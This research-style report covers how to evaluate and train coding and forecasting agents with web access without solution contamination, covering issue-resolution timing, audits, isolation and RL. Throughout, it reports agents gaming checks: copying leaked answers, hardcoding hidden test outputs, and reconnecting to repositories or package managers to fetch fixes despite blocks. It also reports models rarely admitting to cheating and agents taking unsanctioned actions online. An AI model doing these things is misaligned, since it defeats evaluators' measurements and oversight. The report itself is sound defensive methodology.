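An evaluator who allows web access has to finish each run before a solution is published. If the task is to predict a future event, the evaluator sets this deadline by choosing the resolution date. An open mathematical problem may go unsolved for decades. For software issues and contest problems, other people decide when to publish solutions, so the evaluator has to estimate how long they will take.

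### How long software issues stay open

The most useful number would be the time from filing an issue to the first proposed fix. No published study appears to measure it, but several measure how long issues take to close, which is a rough substitute.

*What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (2025) covers 14,585 closed issues in software for running scientific workflows, which are analyses that chain many programs together. Half were closed within about 18 days, but the mean was 191 days because some stayed open for years. In *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem*, Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in Galaxy, one of these workflow systems, where a quarter of closed issues took less than two days and the slowest tenth took more than 16 months. Issues in nf-core, a community collection of ready-made analysis pipelines, took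 a median of 28 days, according to *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026).

The delay also depends on the kind of project and request. *Characterizing Issue Management in Runtime Systems* (2023) reports a median of 58 days for runtime systems, the software that executes other programs. In *Beyond Textual Issues* (2019), bugs with no emoji reactions closed in a median of 3.1 days and enhancement requests with none in 43.8. With at least two reactions, the medians were 25.5 and 230.3 days, perhaps because issues that stay open longer have more time to collect reactions. A benchmark of routine bugs may therefore go only days before solutions are published, and a benchmark of feature requests weeks or months.

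In the table, "not researched" marks delays that still need checking, so data on them may exist.

| Task | Period timed | Median | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy issues | Filing to closing | 15.3 days | A quarter within 1.9 days, a tenth over 497 days; 34% still open | Alam and colleagues |
| nf-core issues | Filing to closing | 27.9 days | Middle half from 4 to 140 days; 21% still open | *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* |
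| Scientific workflow systems, issues | Filing to closing | 18.1 days | Mean 191 days; 31% still open | *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* |
| Runtime systems, issues | Filing to closing | 58 days | Mean 340 days | *Characterizing Issue Management in Runtime Systems* |
| Bugs without reactions | Filing to closing | 3.1 days | – | *Beyond Textual Issues* |
| Enhancements without reactions | Filing to closing | 43.8 days | – | *Beyond Textual Issues* |
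| nf-core pull requests | Proposal to merge | 0.5 days | Mean 8 days | *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* |
| Software issues | Filing to first proposed fix | No study found | – | – |
| Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode problems | Contest to official explanations and contestants' solutions | Not researched | – | – |
| The same contests | Start to first leak | Not researched | – | – |
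| Security contests | Event to write-ups | Not researched | – | – |

An issue's closing date can be earlier or later than the date its fix became public. It is usually later, because the pull request already shows the fix. In nf-core this makes little difference, because the median pull request linked to an issue was merged in less than a day, while the median issue took four weeks to close. Most of the time an issue is open there probably passes before anyone proposes a fix.

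Maintainers also close issues that nobody has fixed. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, including 160 reports of AI-discovered bugs that were closed within 90 days. In 96 of those 160, the discussion never established whether the bug was real, and 71 of the 96 had no follow-up comments. An evaluator who counted every closed issue as solved would underestimate how long tasks remain without a published solution.

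### Whether coding agents shorten the window

Coding agents could considerably shorten the time between an issue being filed and its solution being published, since an agent can start on a fix within minutes. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle whether they have, mostly because it measures a different interval.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' pull requests merged faster, but the difference was negligible. Time to merge starts only once the fix is public, so it doesn't measure how long a task goes without a published solution.

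Comparisons of speed can also go wrong if researchers follow one group for longer. AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, records outcomes up to 30 July 2025. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) used it alongside human pull requests whose outcomes the researchers collected in June 2026, so they could observe a human pull request for up to eleven months longer. Unless researchers apply the same follow-up limit to both groups, they will count slow merges of human pull requests but miss those of agent pull requests, which makes agents look faster.

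Some of agents' unmerged pull requests may contain a correct fix that the maintainers turned down for other reasons, and an evaluator who treats a merge as the end of the window would miss them. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 65% of agents' fix-related pull requests. For GitHub Copilot the share was only 42%, with 36% closed unmerged and 22% still open.

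Liu and colleagues studied AI use in writing and handling bug reports. When a person found the bug and used AI to help investigate or report it, the report was 3.4 percentage points less likely to close within 30 days than other reports from the same project and quarter, and 3.3 points less likely within 90 days. AI-involved reports as a whole showed no significant difference. These results give no sign that AI shortens the time before a solution is published, but they don't measure what happens when an agent writes the fix.

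However, AI can also propose a fix in the bug report itself. Liu and colleagues could identify what the AI had done in 2,084 AI-assisted reports, and in 42% of them it had proposed a fix or workaround. AI was involved in 8.3% of all bug reports in the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% in 2024. If AI proposed fixes as often in that quarter as over the whole period, about 2% of new bug reports included one. Many of the proposals are wrong. Maintainers rejected 54% of the 83 fixes that reporters explicitly labelled as AI-generated, though they also rejected half of the others.

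Maintainers have also begun to use AI, which was involved in 0.07% of their replies in 2024 and 6.9% in August 2026. Automated bots wrote about two-thirds of the AI-involved replies over the whole period. Proposing a fix was the second most common use, after investigating the code. A bot that answers each new issue with a patch would reduce the window to minutes. For now, an evaluator could leave out projects that run these bots, since five projects accounted for 64% of AI-involved replies in 2026.

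### Contests and security competitions

A contest problem has a short window because many people work on it at once. Contestants have a correct program as soon as the judge accepts it, possibly hours before the contest ends, and only the rules keep them from posting it until then. The evaluator should therefore treat the end of the contest as the end of the window, even if the organisers publish their own explanation later. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the window would have lasted five hours.

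A leak during the contest would end the window early, and the evaluator might not notice. A contestant could post a solution in a private chat group that an agent can't reach, or on a public page that a search engine indexes within an hour. The evaluator can check for such leaks afterwards, as it can for software issues.

The same caution applies to security competitions, whose participants publish write-ups like those GPT-5 found for Cybench. Writing one may take longer than posting a finished program, but a single participant can spoil a task by posting the secret string or naming the vulnerability. Before using tasks in the hours or days after an event, an evaluator would have to record when the first solutions appeared for several similar past events.

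### Estimating the window

To estimate how long software issues go without a public fix, the evaluator collects every issue filed in a certain period, including those still open, and records when the first public fix for each appeared. The evaluator then plots the share of issues still without a public fix against the time since filing.

If an issue has gone ten days without a fix, its window is at least ten days, but its final length is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving out censored issues makes the delay look too short, because the slowest issues are the most likely to be still open.

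*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) gives an extreme example. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, resolves issues quickly by the usual measure, but its maintainers have closed only 54% of them, leaving 3,965 open. The paper suggests that they deal with the easiest issues first and put off the rest. The effect is also large in more typical projects. In *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?*, only 69% of issues had closed, and half of those closed within 18 days, so just over a third of all issues closed that quickly.

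The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each time *tᵢ* when at least one issue receives a fix, the evaluator counts the fixes, *dᵢ*, and the issues that were still unsolved and under observation just before, *nᵢ*. The share still unsolved at time *t* is then

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

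Suppose an evaluator tracks ten issues. Three are fixed 1, 3 and 6 days after filing. Two are still unsolved when data collection ends, four days after they were filed. The other five are still unsolved after 30 days. The fix on day 1 leaves 9/10 of the issues unsolved, and the fix on day 3 multiplies this by 8/9, which gives 80%. The two recent issues then drop out, leaving six under observation, so the fix on day 6 multiplies the share by 5/6. An estimated 67% of issues therefore remain unsolved after six days. Using only the three fixed issues would have given a median delay of three days.

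*A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers* (2019) used this kind of analysis to estimate how long issues wait for a first reply, treating unanswered issues as censored. An evaluator could estimate the wait for a first proposed fix in the same way.

The estimate shows how quickly the evaluator has to run the agents. As an illustration, assume that half of all issues receive a public fix within seven days and that the rate is constant, meaning that an unsolved issue has the same chance of being fixed on any day. The share still unsolved after *t* days is

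$$S(t)=2^{-t/7}$$

This leaves 91% of issues unsolved after one day, 67% after four days and 5% after thirty. If people file issues evenly over a 30-day month and an evaluator collects them on the last day, about 32% are still unsolved. If the evaluator needs another 20 days to prepare the tasks and run the agents, only about 4% are still unsolved at the end.

Many issues close almost at once, but those still open after the first few days often stay open for months. Of Galaxy's closed issues, a quarter had closed within 1.9 days, half within 15.3 days, and nine in ten within 497 days. If issues closed at a constant rate with the same median, a quarter would have closed within 6.3 days and nine in ten within 51 days.

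Liu and colleagues' data also suggest a long tail of slow fixes. Bug reports without known AI involvement received an average of 0.53 fix suggestions from maintainers in their first 30 days, counting patches, workarounds and links to pull requests, so at least 47% received none. Maintainers judged about 28% of these reports invalid, so many of those without a suggestion had nothing to fix. But even if none of the invalid reports received a suggestion, about a quarter of the others received none either. Outside contributors may have fixed some of those without any maintainer mentioning it, so the share with no published fix after a month is uncertain, but it is probably well above the 5% in the illustration.

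This long tail is of limited help to a benchmark, because with delayed grading the evaluator can score only the issues that maintainers eventually fix, and these include the ones that close fastest. The fixed issues are therefore the right sample for estimating how many gradable tasks a late start would lose. If Galaxy's closing times are a fair guide, waiting two days would lose about a quarter of them. An evaluator who picks issues that have already been open for months gets a longer remaining window, but these are problems that maintainers have found difficult, unimportant or hard to reproduce.

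### When the benchmark publishes the answers

Evaluators can end the window themselves by publishing their tasks. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a June 2026 release of 860 tasks, each with a ready-made Docker image, a packaged copy of the system in which the task runs. The fixes were already public, but the release makes it easier for an agent that recognises a task to find the pull request that solves it.

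Agents do find answers in published benchmarks. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Scale AI, tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The team logged every page the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the question sets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets.

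The agents found copies with the correct answers for about 3% of questions. The rate was about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In some runs the agent noted that its answer differed from the dataset's and submitted the dataset's answer. When the team blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. The fall can't be explained by the affected questions being easier than the rest, because both runs used the same questions.

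A drop of 15 percentage points in accuracy on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score by only about half a point. But Han and colleagues detected only web addresses on Hugging Face that contained the benchmark's name, so they would have missed answers on blogs and in papers. When they also limited searches to pages dated before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. This suggests that later pages had helped, though some may have contained legitimate information rather than answers.

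The rate also depends on the search tool. In Han and colleagues' 2025 trials, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The team suspects that those agents' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a software update could expose the answers.

Restricting access to the original datasets did not prevent the leaks. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require users to request access on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some of those users had removed the canary string, distinctive text that lets developers recognise test data and exclude it from training.

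*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include links to a benchmark or to a site that hosts datasets or exam questions. In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or its source but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and its answer.

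The team tested an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. The table shows the results for MedMCQA, an older set drawn from medical entrance exams, and lists each question under its most serious leak.

| Most serious leak | Share of questions (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 90 |
| Benchmark metadata | 45 | 84 |
| Question context | 6 | 62 |
| Explicit answer | 24 | 95 |

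Only finding explicit answers seems to have helped the agent. It did worse when it found a benchmark's address or the question's wording than when it found neither, probably because it searches for longer on questions it finds difficult. Counting every visit to a dataset site as cheating would therefore exaggerate the problem.

Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 questions without any leak, which would account for the 4% figure. This comparison assumes that the two groups are equally difficult. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions and got all three right. Without those three questions, it would have scored 23.3%, so the direct effect of finding answers is closer to 1.5 percentage points.

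Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 questions in MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. On harder questions, leaks could raise the score far more.

Both teams published their agents' logs so that others could check the findings. Han and colleagues warn that such logs can spread a benchmark's answers further, but without them nobody outside the team can tell whether an agent copied. Fresh tasks make this conflict easier to resolve because the evaluator can keep the tasks, answers and logs private until every run in a round has finished, then publish everything and start the next round with new tasks.

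## Running fresh tasks with internet access

An evaluator who gives an agent internet access has to show that no solution was public while the agent worked, and that the agent didn't publish one. Existing benchmarks use many of the necessary checks separately. The procedure below combines them for open software issues, and most of it also applies to forecasts and unsolved problems.

### From open issue to score

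1. Write down what the internet access should measure. If the score should show how well an agent repairs bugs with a programmer's usual resources, the agent may read documentation, old discussions and other people's code, but not a finished fix for the same issue. Jain advises evaluators to make this choice clear when they report results.

2. Confirm that no solution exists by searching the comments, linked pull requests, forks and the web. Do this within hours of the start, because the answer can change overnight. Install the project as it stands now. In one of Jain's runs, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the command-line tool jq, but the installed version already had the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the solution.

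3. Record the start time and the exact version of the code. Start every agent and every repeated attempt together, so that they all face the same web.

4. Let the agent read pages and download packages, but not post anything.

5. Lock each answer when the agent finishes or runs out of time, by copying it with a timestamp to a place the agent can't reach. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks, freeze only the files that each task asks for and grade them on a separate offline system. Packages that the agent installed along the way don't carry over.

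6. Search again for solutions as soon as the round ends, and once more after the maintainers merge a fix. Note the earliest time at which anyone could have read a solution.

7. Grade the locked patches with the maintainers' tests, or with another method chosen before the run.

8. Audit the transcript of every run, which is the record of the agent's commands and the pages it opened.

9. Drop the tasks whose solutions an agent could have read, or report them separately, and give the number for each reason.

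### Keeping the agent from posting

When an agent opens a pull request on the real project, it publishes its solution, and every later run on that issue fails the lookup condition. Suppose an evaluator runs four agents one after another, and the first opens a pull request. The other three can find the patch and copy it if it is correct, or may be misled by it if it is wrong.

A rule in the prompt probably won't be enough, since Poolside's rule against copying reduced it but didn't stop it. Cole and colleagues instead limit what the agent can do. Their agent's workspace has no network connection, and separate tools outside it search the web and fetch pages on request. An evaluator could offer the same two tools on the live web and give the agent no account on any site.

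Some agents also need a direct connection from the command line, for example to download code. A proxy (a program that relays the agent's traffic) can block requests that send data. But git downloads projects with the same type of request that websites use for posting, so the evaluator has to write and test exceptions.

An agent can leave traces online even if it only reads. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an Anthropic finding that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent pages that search engines can index. The post warns that an agent that searches for its theory of a bug could therefore leave that theory where a later run will find it. Starting all the attempts together reduces this risk, though a query from the first hour could still turn up in the fortieth hour.

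### An illustrative round with 60 issues

The counts in this example are illustrative. An evaluator starts with 60 open issues from projects that install correctly. One agent gets up to 48 hours on each issue, and all the runs start at the same time.

| Check | Issues removed | Issues left |
|---|---|---|
| Open issues at the start | – | 60 |
| The search before the run finds a solution | 8 | 52 |
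| A fix became public before the agent locked its answer | 4 | 48 |
| No usable maintainer tests within six months | 26 | 22 |
| The transcript shows that the agent read a solution | 2 | 20 |

The first search finds five pull requests, two comments containing code, and one fork with a fix. Over the next 48 hours, people publish fixes for nine of the remaining 52 issues, about the number expected if half of all issues get a public fix within a week. The agent has already locked its answers to five of the nine when the fixes appear, so those five stay in. It is still working on the other four.

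The audit then finds two solutions that both searches missed. One is in a patch that a Linux distribution applied to its own copy of the software, and the other is in an old mailing-list message that describes the bug in different words.

The agent passes on nine of the 20 remaining issues, a score of 45%. An evaluator who skipped these checks would report 14 out of 25, or 56%, if the agent also passed on both issues that the audit removed and on three of the four with fixes published during the run (the fourth never got usable tests). Counting the 26 ungraded issues as failures would give 9 out of 46, or 20%, but nobody knows whether those patches work. The clearest report is "9 of 20 graded tasks, from 60 issues", with the table beside it.

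With a sample of only 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%. The example is also optimistic about the number of gradable tasks. At SWE-rebench's yields, 48 attempts would probably produce about seven. Getting 22 would require projects whose maintainers fix most issues and nearly always add tests.

The checks also remove issues that somebody fixes within two days. These are probably easier than average, so removing them makes the set harder. A slow agent will lose more tasks this way than a fast one, because it locks its answers later. The evaluator should therefore compare agents only on tasks that pass the checks for all of them.

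### Auditing the transcripts

In this example, a reviewer who read ten of the 52 transcripts at random would miss both affected runs about 65% of the time. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. It recommends that evaluators review transcripts with AI tools and describe their review methods when they report results. CAISI gives its own reviewers a list of known tricks and an "other" category for cheating that nobody anticipated.

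Wang and colleagues tested an automated detector for published answers, which uses a language model to judge whether a page the agent retrieved gives direct evidence for the answer. On one set of medical questions, it caught 83.3% of the leaks that human labelers identified and raised no false alarms. On a larger set, people confirmed about 95% of the cases it flagged, but nobody counted the leaks it missed.

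Fresh issues are easier to audit in one respect, because once the maintainers merge a fix, the evaluator can search every transcript for the fix's distinctive lines and the pull request's URL. A matching patch doesn't prove copying, especially when the fix is as short as replacing `$` with `\Z`, so the evaluator needs to find the page or command that gave the agent the solution.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable, since The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models rarely admit to cheating or mention it in their reasoning. Cole and colleagues count an attempt to cheat only when the agent's commands show it. Language models read all 2,912 of their runs, and people checked each finding counted as an attempt. They found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Eight of these runs had earned a score, and setting those scores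 to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

Scoring an affected run as zero makes sense if the agent set out to cheat, but it can be too harsh if the agent came across the answer. Anthropic has handled such cases in two ways. After improving its detector for BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, it found three more tainted answers in Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent result and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent result, it found 11, blocked the leaking pages and ran those questions again. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

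Rerunning a fresh issue on the open web doesn't help, because the fix is easier to find by then. The evaluator can instead repeat the task in isolation and report that result separately, or drop the task for every model. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a coding leaderboard that by default counts only tasks on which no top model cheated successfully. This rule removed 12 of 100 tasks from the first version. After the team moved to three trials per model, it could ignore a tainted trial and score a clean one, so it removed only five tasks. For fresh issues, the extra trials would have to run at the same time as the first.

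### What freshness leaves uncovered

CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. Fresh tasks prevent only solution contamination. An agent with no solution to copy can still write code that satisfies a weak test. In OWE-Bench, 134 of 896 attempts at software tasks passed every check on the cases given to the agents but scored zero on hidden workloads.

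The agent may also find the tests. Jain describes an agent that obtained hidden test files and hardcoded the expected error message. Grading later with the maintainers' tests prevents this, because those tests don't exist while the agent is working. Tests the evaluator wrote in advance have to stay on a system the agent can't reach.

An open connection also exposes outside systems to the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Choosing newer tasks doesn't reduce this risk, and open issues may increase it because they belong to active projects. Read-only tools help, but an evaluator who can't enforce read-only access should keep the agent offline.

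### What the alternatives preserve

Evaluators can also keep solutions away from agents in ways that leave part of the internet, or all of it, available.

| Approach | What the agent can use | Why it can't find the solution | Can others repeat the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed issue, open web | The live web | Nobody has published one | No |
| Package allow-list | Package registries | Other sites are out of reach | Yes |
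| Frozen web copy | Pages up to a set date | The copy is older than the solution | Yes, with access to the copy |
| Private repository | The live web | The owner keeps the code private | Only with the owner's help |
| Newly authored task | The live web, if allowed | The author keeps the solution private | Yes, until a solution leaks |

CAISI originally left the internet open on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software. A package allow-list also lets them do this, and it is safer on unfixed issues than on old ones because no package contains the fix yet. However, agents still lose access to documentation and discussions.

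A frozen copy of the web preserves those too. *RAVine* (2025) used a collection of almost 11 million web documents instead of the live internet. *UniACE* (2026) replaced live search with a fixed collection because pages change, move and disappear, which makes comparisons over time unfair. Some pages its tasks depended on were already gone, so the team had AI agents search for replacements. A frozen copy is useful only if it contains what the task needs, and even a collection as large as *RAVine*'s is a small part of the web.

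Cole and colleagues gave their agents a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026. Agents that searched it for the benchmark's solutions found none, because the copy was older than the tasks' release. Some later information still got through. In an audit of 600 search sessions, four returned material that was newer than the cutoff or had no clear date. The search engine also slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent later.

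Filtering live search results by publication date works much less well than using the frozen copy. In a test reported by Cole and colleagues, a model forecast 150 market questions that had already resolved. With the frozen copy, it did about as well as the market price on the cutoff date. With only a date filter, which lets later content through, its Brier score was 0.052 better than the market's.

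A frozen copy of the web could also keep a task usable while the evaluator waits for tests. Suppose a user files an issue on 3 February and a contributor proposes the first fix on 10 February. In June, when the maintainers' tests are available, the evaluator could run agents with a copy of the web from 9 February and grade them the same day. The agents would find the issue and everything else published by that date, but no fix. The lookup condition would hold for every later run too, but the memory condition would still fail for models trained on the fix.

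Private repositories let agents use the live web as they would at work, which is why Jain prefers them for Cursor's own benchmark. But keeping code off the public web doesn't hide it from an agent with access to the repository. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from its own merged pull requests. In 49 of 339 runs, the agent retrieved the solution, usually from the git history or the project's other branches. It reused the solution directly in 32 of those runs and consulted it in the other 17. After the company removed the later history, blocked GitHub and repeated the runs, the top-ranked agent fell to eighth place. Outsiders also can't inspect the tasks in a private benchmark, so they have to trust its owner.

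Newly written tasks come closest to having both an unpublished solution and a ready verifier. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks that engineers from the freelance network Toptal designed and solved themselves. Each task is a change to a real codebase, usually a public one, and some come from long-open issues. For each task, the engineer had to supply a private solution and a grader that gave that solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For 30 tasks, the grader also had to reject patches designed to cheat.

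Vrdoljak and colleagues use several controls against contamination. They forbid tasks based on bugs that already have a public fix, and they keep 76 of the 100 tasks private. They also compared every task with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates, though some tasks involved the same component as a public one. They monitor the original projects for changes that overlap with the tasks' solutions, because a maintainer could independently make and publish the same change.

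The team still runs every agent offline. Because the solutions are unpublished, it could probably give agents web access on the private tasks with little added risk of copying. The team has released the graders and environments for the 24 public tasks, so an evaluator who allowed web access on those would have to treat them like any other published benchmark.

### Choosing between open access and isolation

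The best reason to give agents internet access during tests is that people use them with it, and a sealed test can't measure how well an agent finds and judges information online. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) similarly points out that, for agents that operate websites, offline copies allow repeatable tests but don't capture the complexity of real sites. It argues that live tests of these agents need stricter methods to keep results comparable.

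Isolation has the advantage that other people can check and repeat it. Evaluators can test a network block by trying to get past it, but they can't prove by searching that no obscure page contained a solution. They can also give a new model the same isolated test next year, whereas an open run on an unfixed issue can happen only once. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that changes to live data can make the expected answer wrong and that sites' bot defences can interrupt a run. Both problems would affect fresh tasks as much as old ones.

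How much a test loses by blocking internet access depends on the task. Cole and colleagues ran five models on all 26 tasks with and without search over the frozen web, and search changed the average score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents searched in 13% of the runs where they could. When the researchers told two models to study earlier work first, the agents searched in 79 of 80 runs, but scores didn't improve. Of the 180 retrieved ideas used in finished solutions, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs. However, the tasks came with documentation, and the team had chosen tasks that would require substantial engineering even after an agent adapted public work. Search could matter more for an ordinary bug report that depends on a linked discussion or an outside service.

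Open internet access suits forecasts, literature searches on unsolved problems, and issues that depend on current information from outside the project. Contest problems, issues with published fixes, hacking challenges, and tests that compare models released years apart are better run in isolation. A package allow-list is usually enough for an open issue whose code and documentation are all in the repository.

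An evaluator who isn't sure how much web access matters for an unsolved issue can run half of the attempts with it and half without, all before anyone publishes a fix. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gap between scores with and without web access mixes copied fixes with legitimate help. An unsolved issue has no fix to copy, so the gap measures how much the agent gains from everything else on the web.

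## Training agents on fresh tasks

Developers also use tasks with verifiers to train agents through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, the verifier gives each attempt a reward, and the developer adjusts the model so that the steps in the better attempts become more likely. The developer repeats this with thousands of other tasks.

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at a task with one another. If attempt *i* earns reward *Rᵢ* and the average reward for the group is *R̄*, the attempt's advantage in the simplest version is

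$$A_i=R_i-\bar R$$

The update makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

### When training rewards a lookup

Suppose an agent tries a hard bug eight times. Seven honest attempts fail and score 0, and the eighth downloads the published fix and scores 1. Subtracting the average score of 0.125 gives the download an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt an advantage of −0.125, so the update trains the model to look for the fix. If one of the honest attempts had also succeeded, the update would have reinforced it as much as the download, because both would have scored 1. Once all eight attempts copy the fix, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the task.

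If an evaluator discovers that an agent looked up published solutions, they can block access to them and rerun the test. But when a developer discovers this only after training, the model has already learned to look up solutions and may do so on other tasks.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding agent on real software issues. The team took the standard precautions of removing each project copy's later history and its link to the original project. But as training went on and the model became more capable, its agents increasingly found other ways to retrieve the original fixes, mostly by reconnecting to the public project or downloading it again.

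Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team left it on and blocked any command that combined a repository link with a download tool, telling the agent that the action was prohibited. According to the report, manual inspection of the runs confirmed that this effectively eliminated the lookups. With the block in place, the agent also learned to work longer, and its average run grew from 50 to 130 turns.

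The rule is narrow, though, because an agent that asked a package manager for the newest release, as o3 did in CAISI's tests, could get the corrected code without naming a repository. Such gaps are more serious in training than in evaluation, because an agent that finds one by luck is rewarded and becomes more likely to use it in the next round. The team had also removed tasks that the model found too easy, since they teach little. The remaining tasks are those on which honest attempts often fail, so looking up the answer gives the largest advantage.

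An agent trained on unsolved issues could keep its internet access, because it couldn't earn reward by looking up a fix. However, unsolved issues are much less suitable for training than for evaluation.

### Late rewards and an outdated model

With delayed grading, the reward arrives only after the maintainers have published a fix and tests. By then the developer may have updated the model many times. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor produces a new version of its coding model about every five hours. In Galaxy, the scientific workflow system, closed issues had been open for a median of 15.3 days. At Cursor's pace, a developer would produce about 73 versions in that time.

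The rewards would then apply to choices that the current model might no longer make. Developers can partly correct for this by weighting each token (a word or piece of a word) in an old attempt by the ratio

$$r=\frac{\text{probability under the current model}}{\text{probability under the model that wrote it}}$$

The ratio stays near 1 while the two models are similar. After weeks of other updates, many tokens will have ratios far from 1, and the usual algorithms ignore some of these tokens to keep training stable. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, warns that even two programs running the same model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which biases the updates.

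The developer could instead leave the model unchanged while waiting, but training would then take far too long. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting agent with only 33 updates, each based on 64 questions with eight attempts per question. If the rewards for each update took 15.3 days to arrive, the 33 updates would take almost 17 months.

An unsolved task can also be used without isolation only until its fix is published. Developers like to reuse tasks, either later in the same training run or for the next model, and after that they can do so only in isolation.

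### How many tasks training needs

The SWE-rebench team keeps its monthly rounds small and curated for evaluation, and the February 2026 round had only 57 tasks. For training, the same team built a separate collection, *SWE-rebench V2*, which has more than 32,000 executable tasks in 20 programming languages. But this larger collection draws on years of GitHub activity, and all its tasks come from pull requests that maintainers have already merged.

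The team began with 29.5 million pull requests and found about 806,000 that had both tests and a linked issue. Further filters left roughly 580,000 candidates, and about one in 18 of these became an executable task. The team also released more than 120,000 tasks with installation instructions but no ready-made environment. For these, a language model wrote the problem statement from the pull request's description and code change, so the statement could reveal the solution to the agent. The team adjusted the model's instructions and filtered out suspicious cases.

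Some companies train on even larger collections. *SWE-Universe* (2026), also from the Qwen team, describes 807,693 environments built from GitHub pull requests. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the team made about 800,000 more tasks by putting bugs into working code and having a model write matching issues. Although the bugs are new, the fix is the original code, which anyone can download if the project is public.

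| Collection | Tasks | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench, February 2026 round | 57 | Fixes merged for recent issues |
| *SWE-rebench V2*, executable | Over 32,000 | Merged fixes for past issues |
| *SWE-rebench V2*, further tasks | Over 120,000 | Past pull requests |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, synthetic | About 800,000 | Bugs added to existing code |
| *SWE-Universe* | 807,693 | Past pull requests |

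Even a small training run on unsolved issues would need a large supply of them and leave most of the agent's attempts ungraded. To match Afifi and colleagues' 33 updates, a developer would need 2,112 gradable issues. At the original SWE-rebench yield of 4.74%, the developer would have to start with about 44,600 open issues. If 31% of those belonged to projects that install, the agent would make about 110,000 attempts, and only 16,900 would receive a grade. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) points out that the pace of software development limits the supply of natural tasks, so it synthesises new ones from historical bug fixes.

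### Training on tomorrow's events

Future events are better suited to live training, since a developer can choose questions that resolve the next day. *FutureWorld* describes a system that collects such questions from 72 websites every evening, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. It selects 500 from an average of about 2,050 suitable questions. The agent attempts each question four times, searching the live web at least once and submitting a probability each time. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, rewards each attempt with the negative of its Brier score, and updates the model.

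The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested the original models and the versions saved after each day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen) generally improved over the eight days. The experiment used only two graphics processors, so training with delayed rewards doesn't necessarily require a large company's resources.

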